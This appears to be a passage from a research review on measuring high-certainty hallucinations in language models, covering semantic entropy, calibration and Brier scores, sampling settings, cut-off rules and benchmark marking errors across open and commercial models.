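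A few of the persistent errors also depend on which answers the benchmark accepts. When asked to name Americans who won the Nobel Prize in Physics, Llama 3 8B Instruct chose the option with Richard Feynman and Enrico Fermi. The benchmark counts this as wrong, presumably because Fermi was born in Italy, although he later became a US citizen.

In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested whether frequency in the training data can push a model towards one answer. They invented 50 pairs of people and continued training three models on facts about them. The two people in each pair had some facts in common, but the training text repeated one of these facts more often for one person than for the other. They measured how far a mention of that fact shifted the model's preference between the two people, in log-probability per token. When the fact appeared equally often for both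 people, the shift was almost zero. At the most unequal exposure, it reached 0.564 for Ministral 3, 0.232 for Qwen2.5 and 0.064 for Llama 3.2.

The experiment supports the idea that a common association can bias a model towards an answer, and it shows that the strength of this bias varies a lot between models. But it measures preference between two invented people, so it doesn't show how often the bias causes high-certainty errors about real people.

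Tong and colleagues divide hallucinations into four kinds: the model lacks the knowledge, has learned something false, is distracted by part of the prompt, or reasons unstably. They find that the mix differs between benchmarks, and use this to explain why no kind of detector is best on all of them. A model can repeat the same error because it learned from false text or because a phrase in the prompt distracts it, so you can't tell the cause from a high share of high-certainty hallucinations on a benchmark.

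### Semantic entropy on TruthfulQA

Cho and colleagues measured the certainty of free-text answers to TruthfulQA by computing semantic entropy from five answers per question, drawn at a temperature of 0.7. Mean entropy was 0.060 for right answers and 0.115 for wrong ones. As a detector, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.58, the same score they list for Qwen2 7B. The three other models in that comparison scored between 0.55 and 0.60.

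Mean semantic entropy is very low for both right and wrong answers. When one of five answers disagrees with the rest, semantic entropy by counting is 0.50. The mean for wrong answers is 0.115, so at most 23% of them can have reached that value. With a cut-off of 0.50, at least 77% of the wrong answers would therefore count as high-certainty hallucinations. At least 88% of the right answers were also below 0.50. A user of these models would learn very little about whether an answer was right from seeing that it was stable.

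How well a certainty measure works for the same model can vary widely between benchmarks. Cho and colleagues tested P(True) with Qwen2 7B on 500 items from each of four benchmarks. The AUROC was 0.952 on SciQ, 0.931 on FEVER and 0.925 on CommonsenseQA, but 0.477 on TruthfulQA, which is slightly worse than guessing. P(True) clearly works for this model on the other three benchmarks, so the low score comes from a poor match between the measure and TruthfulQA's questions. None of these scores measures the share of errors that the model makes with high certainty.

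Ganesh and colleagues found something similar with four uncertainty scores on their three main benchmarks. For each model, they averaged each score over right answers and over wrong answers, and tested whether the two averages differed reliably across the 16 models. They did the same for persistent and varying answers. At the 5% significance level, the scores distinguished persistent from varying answers in 11 of the 12 combinations of score and benchmark, but right from wrong answers in only six. On TruthfulQA, none of the four scores distinguished right from wrong answers.

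They conclude that these detectors measure consistency rather than correctness. This fairly describes the TruthfulQA results but is too strong for Med-HALT, where three of the four scores distinguished right from wrong answers. They also point out that averaging can hide some of a score's ability to predict individual errors.

### Database queries

Companies use language models to turn plain-English questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, tested a more recent model, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, on Spider, a benchmark with 1,034 such questions. The model answered each question five times, and the system compared the tables the queries returned. An answer passed if at least four of the five results agreed, including the one the user would see, and further checks found no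 fault.

Of the answers that passed, which count as certain here, 4.3% were wrong, compared with 7.4% of all answers. For a user who sees only passed answers, requiring agreement therefore cut the error rate by less than half. The system withheld 8.8% of the right answers, so right answers that passed were at most 84% of all answers. Wrong answers that passed were therefore at most 3.8% of all answers and at most about half of all errors. The true figures are probably lower, because the system also has a middle category of answers that it shows with a warning.

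Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, marked the answers. Two people checked ten of its marks and agreed with all of them, but ten is too few to rule out a marking error rate of several per cent. An error rate that high would matter a great deal, because only 4.3% of the passed answers are wrong.

Models can repeat an error on a database question because they lack information about the data, rather than because of a popular myth. In an example from Venkat and Anjali, someone asks how many sites in one state hold a certain chemical. The obvious query counts the rows with that state in the location column and returns 2. The right answer is 213, because the organisation stopped filling in that column years ago and now records the state at the start of each site's identifier. The model can't learn this from the database, so it could easily write the same wrong query all five times, and a different model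 would probably write it too.

The ceiling of about half applies only to GPT-5.1. On the financial questions in *Confidently Wrong*, the share differed nearly fivefold between two models of the same size, so a figure from one model is weak evidence about language models in general.

### Languages with less training text

The evidence on languages consists of detector scores. In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) tested four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They translated about 7,400 questions about capitals, countries and official languages from English into German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu, and added multiple-choice questions on science and the humanities. The models' accuracy fell sharply in the languages with less training text. The detectors' AUROC usually fell much less, and in some cases was higher than in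 English.

This is weak evidence about high-certainty errors. If the model repeated most of the extra errors in Bengali or Urdu every time, detectors based on repeated sampling should do much worse in those languages. But the best detector in the study was a classifier trained on the model's internal states, which can catch repeated errors, so its steady scores don't show how many of the errors were of this kind.

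One example suggests that some of these errors have more to do with language than with knowledge. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters correctly named Mertzon as the seat of Irion County, Texas, when asked in English and in German. In Hindi it answered Albemarle, and in Bengali it named another wrong town. Because the model can produce the right answer, a loose enough test would count the Hindi reply as a known-answer error.

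Translation faults would also affect counts of stable errors in these languages. Datta and colleagues checked 600 translated items by hand and found about 90% correct. Most of the faults were typing errors or variant spellings of names. An unusual spelling in a reference answer would make right answers count as stable errors, and this would happen more often than in English.

### Small models in different domains

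*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) compared six detectors on four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, using 50 questions from each of three domains. Semantic entropy was higher for right answers than for wrong ones, the reverse of what the method assumes, so the wrong answers were, if anything, more consistent in meaning. A simpler check of agreement between samples worked only modestly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.638.

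The models hallucinated 37 times as often in the worst domain as in the best. With 200 answers per domain, the best domain can have had at most five hallucinations, far too few to estimate what share of them were high-certainty. The same problem arises in any field where models are mostly right, because the share is then calculated from only a few errors, and a single marking mistake can change it by many percentage points.

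## What is known about current commercial models

Most studies that count high-certainty errors use open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, because anyone can download such a model and see every probability it computes. The commercial models that most people use, such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, run on the companies' own computers, so outside researchers can see much less of what these models compute.

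### What outsiders can measure

Companies often withhold token probabilities, as Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini is one exception, and Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, used its token probabilities to compute P(True).

Many commercial models also write hidden reasoning before they answer. According to *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026), GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro return only a summary of this reasoning, while the open models DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking return all of it. So an outsider usually can't tell whether a commercial model considered the right answer and then dropped it.

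Anyone can ask a commercial model for its confidence or ask it the same question many times, but with less control than over an open model. Ding could not set the temperature for three Claude models, which reasoned internally even when asked for a direct answer. Companies can also change the model they offer under the same name. Ding's main data came from students who had not recorded which version of GPT-4.1 they used, and nobody can recover that information now.

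Researchers usually test commercial models without web search, so most of the figures below describe what a model can recall. Many products now include search, and models with search and other tools scored almost perfectly on *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a cleaned-up version of the SimpleQA benchmark. Someone who uses a model with search should therefore see fewer errors on questions like these.

### Asking the same question up to 100 times

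OpenAI researchers introduced SimpleQA in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024). It has 4,326 short questions, each with a single answer. The question writers kept a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI models was wrong, so error rates on SimpleQA are much higher than in ordinary use.

To test calibration, Wei and colleagues asked models each question 100 times at a temperature of 1 and compared how often the most common answer appeared with how often it was right. For every model, accuracy rose with frequency. OpenAI's o1-preview was the best calibrated, with accuracy roughly equal to frequency. If this also held for answers that o1-preview gave all 100 times, its unanimous errors would be rare. But Wei and colleagues published only a graph of averages, without a count of repeated errors, and they matched answers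 by exact text rather than by meaning.

Wang and colleagues ran a similar test on five commercial models available in spring 2026. They drew 50 answers per question and used GPT-5.4 to group the answers by meaning. To summarise the results as a calibration error, they sort answers into ten bands by confidence and average the gap between each band's mean confidence and its accuracy, giving more weight to bands with more answers.

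Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence, of which 30 are right, and 40 answers with 50% confidence, of which 16 are right. Its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 40 percentage points in the first group and 10 in the second, so the calibration error is 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 10 = 28 points. The confidence can come from any certainty measure. Wang and colleagues used both agreement among the 50 answers and stated confidence. The table shows their results on SimpleQA and an upper limit on unanimous errors calculated from those results.

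| Model | Right | Calibration error of agreement | Calibration error of stated confidence | Unanimous errors, as a share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 33.6% | 19.8 | 51.5 | at most 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.2% | 35.3 | 20.3 | at most 77% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.9% | 18.1 | 37.7 | at most 62% |
| Grok 4.20 | 22.9% | 36.5 | 60.6 | at most 50% |
| Mistral Large | 26.0% | 52.2 | 60.2 | at most 74% |

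The calibration error puts a ceiling on the share of answers that can be unanimous errors. A wrong answer that appears in all 50 samples has 100% agreement and zero accuracy, so it adds a gap of 100 points to the top band. Each right answer in that band can offset at most 10 points, because the band starts at 90% agreement. As a share of all answers, unanimous errors therefore can't exceed the calibration error plus a tenth of the share of right answers. For GPT-5.4, this is 19.8 + 3.4 = 23.2% of all answers, or 35% of the 66.4% that were not right. These ceilings are too loose to show whether commercial models differ from the largest open models, in which about 30% of errors were unanimous in Tan and colleagues' test.

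Wang and colleagues also report that Claude Opus 4.6's average agreement was 83.5%. Even if all of its right answers were unanimous, its most common answer must have appeared in at least 68% of the samples, on average, when that answer was wrong. Some of these wrong answers may have been refusals, though. Wang and colleagues describe no separate category for refusals, and they kept 4,290 of the 4,326 questions for Claude. In Wei and colleagues' test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 35% of the questions. If Opus 4.6 replied 50 times that it did not know, the method might count this as a perfectly stable error. Counting refusals as errors could also help explain why Claude's stated confidence was much closer to its accuracy than its agreement was.

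Wang and colleagues don't report how many errors were unanimous, though they could count them from their existing samples. A search in October 2026 found no published share of unanimous errors on open factual questions for any frontier model released in 2026.

### Repeated errors on multiple-choice questions and agent tasks

Multiple-choice tests give more direct counts. Ding used answers that 53 students in a graduate course collected from GPT-4.1 models on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options. Each student asked each assigned question 50 times. In 77% of these sets of 50, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, and 48% of these repeated answers were wrong. Repeated wrong answers made up about 37% of all sets and 71% of errors. For GPT-4.1 mini, which was slightly more accurate, they made up just under half of errors. This fits the trend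 in open models, where larger models tend to repeat more of their errors.

Ding also asked Claude Opus 4.7 each of 48 questions ten times. The model gave the same answer at least eight times on 88% of the questions, and 36% of these answers were wrong. These wrong answers made up about 75% of its errors, but they came from only around 15 questions.

Part of this stability comes from the multiple-choice format. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1's most common choice had the same content in every order for only 56% of them. A model that favours one position can give the same wrong letter 50 times without being sure of the answer, so these shares can't substitute for the missing figures on open questions.

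Ku found that when frontier models got a question wrong on the LSAT, the US law school admission test, they usually gave the same wrong answer all five times they were asked. This finding rests on few errors, since GPT-5 got only about 12 of 1,037 questions wrong. Taking the majority of five answers did not meaningfully improve accuracy, as one would expect if most errors recur.

*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) studied models working as agents, which complete tasks in several steps. It counted a model as consistent on a task if repeated runs followed at most two different sequences of steps. GPT-5 was right on 85.9% of the tasks where it was consistent and 53.1% of the others. Gemini 3 Pro was right on 86.5% and 41.2%, respectively, so both models were wrong on about 14% of the tasks where they were consistent. Easy tasks account for part of the accuracy gap between consistent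 and inconsistent tasks, and two runs can follow the same steps but give different answers.

### Stated confidence on Humanity's Last Exam

Stated confidence is the easiest certainty measure to collect from a commercial model. The best-known source is *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), or HLE, a benchmark of expert-level questions in which models give a confidence from 0% to 100% with each answer. Its version of calibration error is the square root of the average squared gap, so large gaps count for more. In the example with gaps of 40 and 10 points, this gives √(0.6 × 40² + 0.4 × 10²) = 31.6 instead of 28.

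*HLE-Verified* (2026) tested models on the original HLE questions and on a corrected version. Gemini 3 Pro got 40.4% of the original set right and 48.2% of the corrected set, and the corrections lowered its calibration error from 56 points to 49. Both results fit a model that reports 96% or 97% confidence in every answer, although a mix of confidence levels could produce the same scores.

Wang and colleagues report newer values for five other models, using the version that averages the gaps without squaring them. The last column below gives the lowest average confidence that each model could have stated in its wrong answers if it was overconfident in every band, which is fairly safe to assume when at least four answers in five are wrong.

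| Model | Right on HLE | Calibration error | Average stated confidence in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 10.1% | 68.0 | at least 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.5% | 45.6 | at least 57% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 15.1% | 79.2 | at least 93% |
| Grok 4.20 | 6.9% | 73.2 | at least 79% |
| Mistral Large | 5.3% | 81.4 | at least 86% |

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had an accuracy of 15.1% on HLE and a calibration error of 79.2%. If it was overconfident throughout, its average stated confidence was the sum of the two, 94.3%. Even if its right answers averaged 100%, its wrong answers averaged at least 93%. By this measure, most of its errors on HLE were high-certainty hallucinations at any ordinary cut-off. However, Wang and colleagues entered 100% when they could not find a confidence in a reply, which raises the figures for any model that often left it out.

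Calibration error is a poor guide to how many errors are high-certainty. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model scores a perfect zero if it gives every answer the same confidence, equal to its accuracy. Kalai and colleagues argue that the calibration error reported for Humanity's Last Exam does not measure hallucination. A model could be wrong every time and still score zero if it stated 0% confidence in each answer.

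A low calibration error can also be misleading. A model that claims 100% confidence in everything and is right 98% of the time has a calibration error of only 2 points, yet all of its errors are high-certainty. The score therefore depends heavily on how hard the questions are. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) found that reasoning models were overconfident, but that their overconfidence was less obvious on tests where they were nearly always right.

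*ConfidenceBench* (2026) uses the Brier score, which avoids some of these problems. The score is the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and someone who guesses among four options and states 25% each time scores 0.1875 on average. Five of the 15 models did worse. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score among the models, 0.103, and a human tester scored 0.105. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered the most questions correctly (82.7%) but was not the best calibrated.

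The Brier score also limits how many high-certainty errors a model can have made. A wrong answer with a stated confidence of 90% or more adds at least 0.81 to the total, so at most 13% of Claude's answers can have been errors of this kind.

### Wrong answers and refusals

Public leaderboards more often report how many questions a model gets wrong and how many it declines. These figures measure willingness to answer, and a wild guess counts the same as an error the model would repeat 50 times. Wei and colleagues' results on SimpleQA show how much that willingness varies. The last column gives wrong answers as a share of all responses that were not right.

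| Model | Right | Declined | Wrong | Wrong, as a share of responses that were not right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1% | 75.3% | 19.6% | 21% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 35.0% | 36.1% | 51% |
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 9.2% | 48.1% | 84% |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 1.0% | 60.8% | 98% |

Claude 3 Haiku knew the fewest answers of these four models but has the best figure in the last column, because it declined three-quarters of the questions. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, calls this ratio the "hallucination rate" on its Omniscience benchmark. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) found that a model's general intelligence score did not reliably predict a low hallucination rate. MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b, for example, had strong intelligence scores but high hallucination rates.

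The hallucination rate on this benchmark is easy to misread because it counts wrong answers as a share of wrong answers and refusals, not of all responses. The website Live in the Future reports that GPT-5.5 had a hallucination rate of 86% and also the highest accuracy so far, 57%. If these second-hand figures are right, 86% of the remaining 43% of responses were wrong, which is about 37% of all responses, and the other 6% were refusals.

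A model with a low hallucination rate can also make a high share of its errors with high certainty. If it declines to answer whenever it is unsure, the only errors left are those it makes with high certainty.

### Whether tests teach models to guess

Kalai and colleagues argue that the way developers score models encourages the models to guess. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore scores better on average than "I don't know", and developers who train and select models for high scores will tend to get models that guess. *Nature* has since published the paper, according to Live in the Future.

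As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose deducting points for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a refusal earns 0, and a wrong answer loses k points. If a model's answer has probability p of being right, giving it earns p − k(1 − p) points on average, which is positive only if p is greater than k/(1 + k). With no penalty, the model should always guess. With k = 1 it should answer only if it is more than 50% sure, and with k = 9 only if it is more than 90% sure. Wei and colleagues had discussed such a penalty in 2024 and noted that every model they tested would have scored below zero with k = 9.

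The argument explains well why models rarely decline to answer, but it is less clear that it explains high-certainty errors. The paper's opening example, three different wrong birthdays, is the kind of error that repeated sampling catches. A model that is 95% sure of a falsehood should still answer even with k = 9. Xu and colleagues' tests also found that open models were less likely to refuse on their high-certainty errors than on their other errors.

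The evidence is also mostly mathematical. Santosh Vempala, one of the four authors, called the work "entirely theoretical" in a talk. To test the claim about scoring, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models under different scoring rules and compare their errors.

The same search found no direct rebuttal, but other researchers explain hallucination differently. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes two other explanations. One is that training on human preferences causes some hallucinations, because people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. This could produce stable errors without any pressure to guess. The other is a 2024 mathematical proof that no language model can avoid hallucination on every possible input.

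Kalai and colleagues accept that no model will ever answer everything correctly, but they deny that hallucinations are inevitable, because a model can decline to answer when it is uncertain. The disagreement is partly about definitions, since the proof counts any mismatch between a model's output and the true answer as a hallucination, which would seem to include refusals.

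## How sampling settings, cut-offs and marking errors change the figures

Published estimates of the share of errors made with high certainty range from under 5% to over 90%. Much of that range would remain even if every study had tested the same model on the same questions, because researchers also choose how many samples to draw, at what temperature, where to put the cut-off and how to mark the answers. The effect of each choice can be roughly estimated.

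### How many samples must agree

If a model gives a particular wrong answer with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that all k samples give that answer is p^k. For p = 0.95, this is 0.86 with three samples and 0.46 with fifteen, so a test that requires fifteen matching samples will miss the mistake more than half the time, even though the model makes it 19 times out of 20.

The table shows that a majority rule is much easier to pass than the stricter rules. The chance that at least two of three samples give the answer is 3p²(1 − p) + p³.

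| Probability of the wrong answer in one sample | At least 2 of 3 | All 3 | All 5 | All 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.01 | under 0.001 |
| 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.005 |
| 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.21 |
| 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| 0.99 | over 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.86 |

An error has a 50% chance of passing the two-of-three test if p is 0.5, the all-five test if p is 0.87, and the all-fifteen test if p is 0.955.

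In an invented set of 100 errors, a model repeats 20 with probability 0.99, 20 with probability 0.9, 30 with probability 0.7 and 30 with probability 0.4, and its other answers to the same questions are all wrong and all different. About 74 of these errors pass the two-of-three test, 36 pass the all-five test and 21 pass the all-fifteen test. For Qwen2.5 7B on TriviaQA, Darshan and colleagues counted 77% with the two-of-three test, and Tan and colleagues counted 19% with the all-fifteen test. The invented mix isn't evidence of how Qwen's errors are spread, but it shows that one set of errors could produce figures close to both.

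Estimates of semantic entropy are also unreliable when they use few samples. If a model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, its true semantic entropy is 0.33. But five samples will all agree 59% of the time, and an estimate from counts will then be zero.

Ciosek and colleagues reduce this problem by using token probabilities as well as counts. If a model gives the exact answer "Sydney" a probability of 0.85, the probability of that meaning must be at least 0.85, however few samples the researchers draw. Their method averages the entropy of many possible distributions over meanings, giving more weight to those that fit the counts and excluding those that break such limits. It matched the method of Farquhar and colleagues at detecting hallucinations with 59% as many samples.

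Researchers can also avoid sampling. Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*, searched for ten highly probable answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning and added up the probabilities in each group. This gives a direct estimate of p, so a study could report the number of errors at each level of p without choosing a k. The method requires access to token probabilities, and it works best for short answers, because a long answer has too many possible wordings for ten to cover.

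### Temperature

Temperature changes p itself. At temperature T, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one. For example, if a model gives one single-token answer a probability of 0.7 and another 0.3, a temperature of 0.5 squares these to 0.49 and 0.09, which rescale to about 0.84 and 0.16.

The table applies this to two invented questions. At temperature 1, the model's wrong answer has a probability of 0.7 on the first question and 0.9 on the second. One other answer has the remaining probability in each case.

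| Temperature | 0.7 becomes | Chance that 15 samples all give it | 0.9 becomes | Chance that 15 samples all give it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.5% | 0.90 | 21% |
| 0.8 | 0.74 | 1% | 0.94 | 39% |
| 0.7 | 0.77 | 2% | 0.96 | 53% |
| 0.5 | 0.84 | 8% | 0.99 | 83% |

The second error would usually fail a fifteen-sample test at temperature 1 but pass it at 0.5, the temperature Tan and colleagues used.

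Temperature also affects which questions count as errors. If the less likely answer to the first question is correct, three samples will all be wrong 34% of the time at temperature 1 and 60% of the time at 0.5. If a question counts as hallucinated only when every sample is wrong, lowering the temperature would produce more hallucinations in this case, but fewer on questions where the more likely answer is correct.

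Many studies also use nucleus sampling, which restricts the choice to the most likely tokens whose probabilities together reach a set threshold. Ji and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 with a threshold of 90%. At these settings, a wrong one-token answer with a probability of 0.92 comes up every time, because it reaches the threshold on its own. Without nucleus sampling, the chance that ten samples all give that answer is only 43%. Two studies that both report a temperature of 1 can therefore count very different numbers of unanimous errors.

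### Where the cut-off falls

The effect of the cut-off is easiest to see on a single set of answers. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, 700 of them correctly, and researchers draw ten samples for each. To keep the example simple, agreement takes only five values:

| Samples that agree | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 420 | 45 |
| 9 of 10 | 120 | 30 |
| 8 of 10 | 60 | 20 |
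| 6 of 10 | 70 | 60 |
| 3 of 10 | 30 | 145 |

Four ways of setting the cut-off give these results:

| Rule for the cut-off | Agreement needed | Share of errors that are certain | Error rate among certain answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 10 of 10 | 15% | 10% |
| Above the mean of right answers (0.896) | 9 of 10 | 25% | 12% |
| Best separation, equal numbers of right and wrong answers | 8 of 10 | 32% | 14% |
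| Best separation, all answers | 6 of 10 | 52% | 19% |

The share of errors that count as certain more than triples from the first rule to the last, although the answers are the same. Tan and colleagues require unanimity, Xu and colleagues set the cut-off at the mean certainty of right answers, and Simhi and colleagues use the cut-off that best separates equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The four rules can rank differently on other data. For example, if the model were less consistent when right, the mean would fall and more errors would count as certain under that rule.

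A fixed cut-off doesn't move in this way, but its effect can depend on the confidence measure. *ECUAS$_n$* (2026), which proposes a way to score systems that attach a confidence to each answer, compares several measures on TriviaQA questions. For Ministral 3 8B, the probability of the whole answer and P(True) ranked right answers above wrong ones about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.90, but their calibration errors were 31 and 6 percentage points. A cut-off of 0.9 would therefore probably select answers with quite different error rates on the two measures.

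### First tokens and matching rules

Using the first token's probability makes the result depend on how the software splits text into tokens. Suppose a model answers "1967" and the software splits this into "19" and "67". The model gives "19" a probability of 0.95 and then "67" a probability of 0.3. The answer looks nearly certain by its first token, but that token gives only the century. The probability of the whole answer is 0.29, and the geometric mean of the two token probabilities, which Tan and colleagues use, is 0.53.

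The first token can also make a model look less certain than it is. A model that is sure the answer is Paris might begin with "Paris", "The" or "It" and divide its probability among the three. A solved example in the prompt, like those in the experiments by Simhi and colleagues, should reduce this problem by showing the model how to begin, but it does not help with the date.

Repeated sampling relies on software to judge whether two answers mean the same thing, and the rule for combining these judgements can magnify the software's mistakes. In Tan and colleagues' test, an error passes only if the software matches all 120 pairs of answers. If the software wrongly rejected 1% of matching pairs at random, only about 30% of truly unanimous errors would pass (0.99^120). The real loss is probably much smaller, because short answers at a low temperature are often identical, and the software should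 nearly always match identical wordings.

Darshan and colleagues grouped answers more leniently, adding an answer to a group if it matched any one member. Three answers could therefore count as the same when the first matched the second and the second matched the third, even if the first and third did not match. Replacing word overlap with mutual implication moved between 15% and 47% of hallucinations from one group to the other, depending on the model and question set.

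Wei and colleagues matched answers by exact text, which treats "12 May" and "May 12" as different answers and so would make a model seem less certain than it was.

Refusals cause another problem, because software that groups answers by meaning will often put them all together. Ji and colleagues give the example of a question about which TV creatures ate Blue String Pudding. The model replied ten times, in varying words, that it didn't know, so the semantic entropy was zero. On PopQA, they classed 31.0% of the responses as consistent refusals, 24.9% as partial refusals, 17.2% as hallucinations and 26.9% as correct. If they had counted every response that wasn't correct as an error, at least 42% of the errors would have been unanimous refusals.

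### Why marking errors gather among certain errors

Models are usually more certain of their right answers than of their wrong ones. When a faulty reference answer or an error in the marking software causes a right answer to be marked wrong, that answer will therefore usually look like a high-certainty hallucination.

Suppose a model is certain of 700 answers, of which 665 are right, and uncertain of 300, of which 150 are right. Suppose also that 2% of the reference answers are faulty, so that 2% of the right answers are marked wrong.

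| | Certain answers | Uncertain answers |
|---|---|---|
| Truly right | 665 | 150 |
| Truly wrong | 35 | 150 |
| Right but marked wrong | 13 | 3 |
| All answers marked wrong | 48 | 153 |

Of the 48 apparent high-certainty errors, 13 (27%) are correct answers marked wrong, compared with only 2% of the apparent uncertain errors. These marking errors raise the measured share of errors that are high-certainty from 19% (35 of 185) to 24% (48 of 201), and the measured error rate among high-certainty answers from 5% to 6.9%.

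As models improve, faulty reference answers account for a larger share of apparent high-certainty errors. If 693 of the 700 certain answers were right, there would be 7 real errors and 14 false ones, where a right answer was marked wrong. When the true error rate among certain answers equals the rate of faulty reference answers, about half of the apparent high-certainty errors are false.

Marking wrong answers as right matters less in these examples, because so few of the wrong answers are certain ones. If the marking software wrongly accepted 2% of the 35 certain wrong answers, it would hide less than one error. The effect could be larger on a benchmark whose reference answers include popular falsehoods, because a model that repeated them would be marked right.

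OpenAI found the same effect on SimpleQA when a person answered the questions. After two people had agreed on each reference answer, Wei and colleagues gave 1,000 of the questions to a third person, and the marking software rejected 56 of that person's answers. Wei and colleagues checked all 56 by hand and found that the software had wrongly rejected 15. Another 28 differed from the reference because of a problem with the question or its sources. In one case, two reputable websites gave different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the US Naval Reserve. Only 13 were the person's own mistakes, so about three-quarters of the apparent errors came from the marking, the questions or their sources.

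### What audits of the benchmarks found

From the 28 cases, Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions are faulty, most commonly because of ambiguous wording, contradictory sources or more than one correct answer. This is a low rate for a set of obscure questions, but the example above shows that even a 2% rate of faulty questions can account for a large share of the high-certainty errors.

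Google researchers found more problems when they built *SimpleQA Verified* from the same questions. They cut 12% of the 1,218 questions left at one stage, removing 101 that were ambiguous or whose sources supported different answers, and then 44 numerical questions whose sources differed from the reference answer by more than 5%. They also gave the remaining numerical questions a range of acceptable answers. For the longitude of Lilongwe, for example, anything from 33.7586 to 33.8022 counts as right. Together these steps raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 54.0 to 58.4 on a scale that combines accuracy over all questions with accuracy over those the model attempted.

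The 12% is not an estimate for SimpleQA as a whole, because when the researchers had to choose between questions, they kept the ones that three leading models all got wrong. This favours questions with faulty reference answers, since a model that gives the true answer will not match the reference. OpenAI had made a similar selection for SimpleQA itself by dropping questions that its own models all answered correctly, so the same bias may have added faults from the start.

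Wang, Hofweber and colleagues checked 50 TriviaQA questions by hand and found three wrong reference answers. The software had marked the model's answer wrong on all three questions. Because the sample is small, the result is compatible with a true error rate in the reference answers of anywhere between about 2% and 16%.

*ECUAS$_n$* reports that the automatic marks on TriviaQA were "often wrong", so it uses 455 selected questions with answers marked by hand. The errors in the automatic marks greatly affected how systems ranked. On the hand-marked questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash got about 6.4% wrong (29 answers). If 3% of the reference answers had been faulty and nobody had corrected them, about 13 of its right answers would have been counted as errors alongside the 29 real ones.

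The evidence for Natural Questions does not include a comparable rate. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) used 3,610 of its questions and 2,000 from TriviaQA, and removed those with clearly wrong reference answers and those whose answers change over time, such as who the current US president is. Some reference answers with factual errors remained, and the paper prints four faulty examples. Questions whose answers have changed are especially likely to produce false high-certainty errors, because a model may give the newer answer with high certainty and be marked wrong.

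When software marks answers by comparing exact text, differences in wording can cause more errors than faulty references. *NeurIPS 2020 EfficientQA Competition* (2021) examines answers from a question-answering contest that human raters accepted even though they did not match the reference. Among answers the raters called definitely correct, 60% meant the same as the reference, as with "about 930 BCE" and "around 930 BCE", and 14% differed in their level of detail. The reference was wrong for 2% of these answers and for 6% of those the raters called possibly correct. Using a language model to mark answers should fix most of the wording problems, but not the faulty references. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) found label errors in fifteen benchmarks, including HotpotQA, which Darshan and colleagues used.

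### Which stable errors were false

Ji and colleagues examined answers that had low semantic entropy but that the software had marked as hallucinations. They sorted the causes into five kinds and gave an example of each, all with a semantic entropy of zero. In one, the model was asked for a third divided by a half and repeatedly calculated 3 ÷ 0.5 = 6. In another, the answer that the software marked was "quinoline", but all ten samples gave the correct answer, "quinine". Semantic entropy measures only the samples, so this error looked certain even though the model had not repeated it. Tan and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring the samples to match the marked answer.

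The other three examples are marking errors. The model defined fission correctly, but the accepted answers were forms of "Split", including titles of a song and an album. It classed plovers as Charadriiformes, the order they belong to, but the reference answer was "waders". In the third example, the marking software rejected "America" as the name of the yacht that won the 1851 race around the Isle of Wight. Ji and colleagues blame the software, but the accepted answers they print are names for the country, so the reference list was also wrong. They give no counts, so these examples show that some stable errors are marking errors, but not how many.

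Darshan and colleagues re-marked LLaDA's majority errors, using software to find correct answers that were worded differently. It found 4 among the 387 errors on TriviaQA, 2 among 404 on HotpotQA and none among 423 on PopQA. A looser check found at most 11, 7 and 1. Differences in wording therefore hardly affect their figures for LLaDA. But the software used the same reference answers, so it couldn't detect mistakes in them. Marking errors also matter least for weak models, and LLaDA got at least half of the questions wrong on every dataset.

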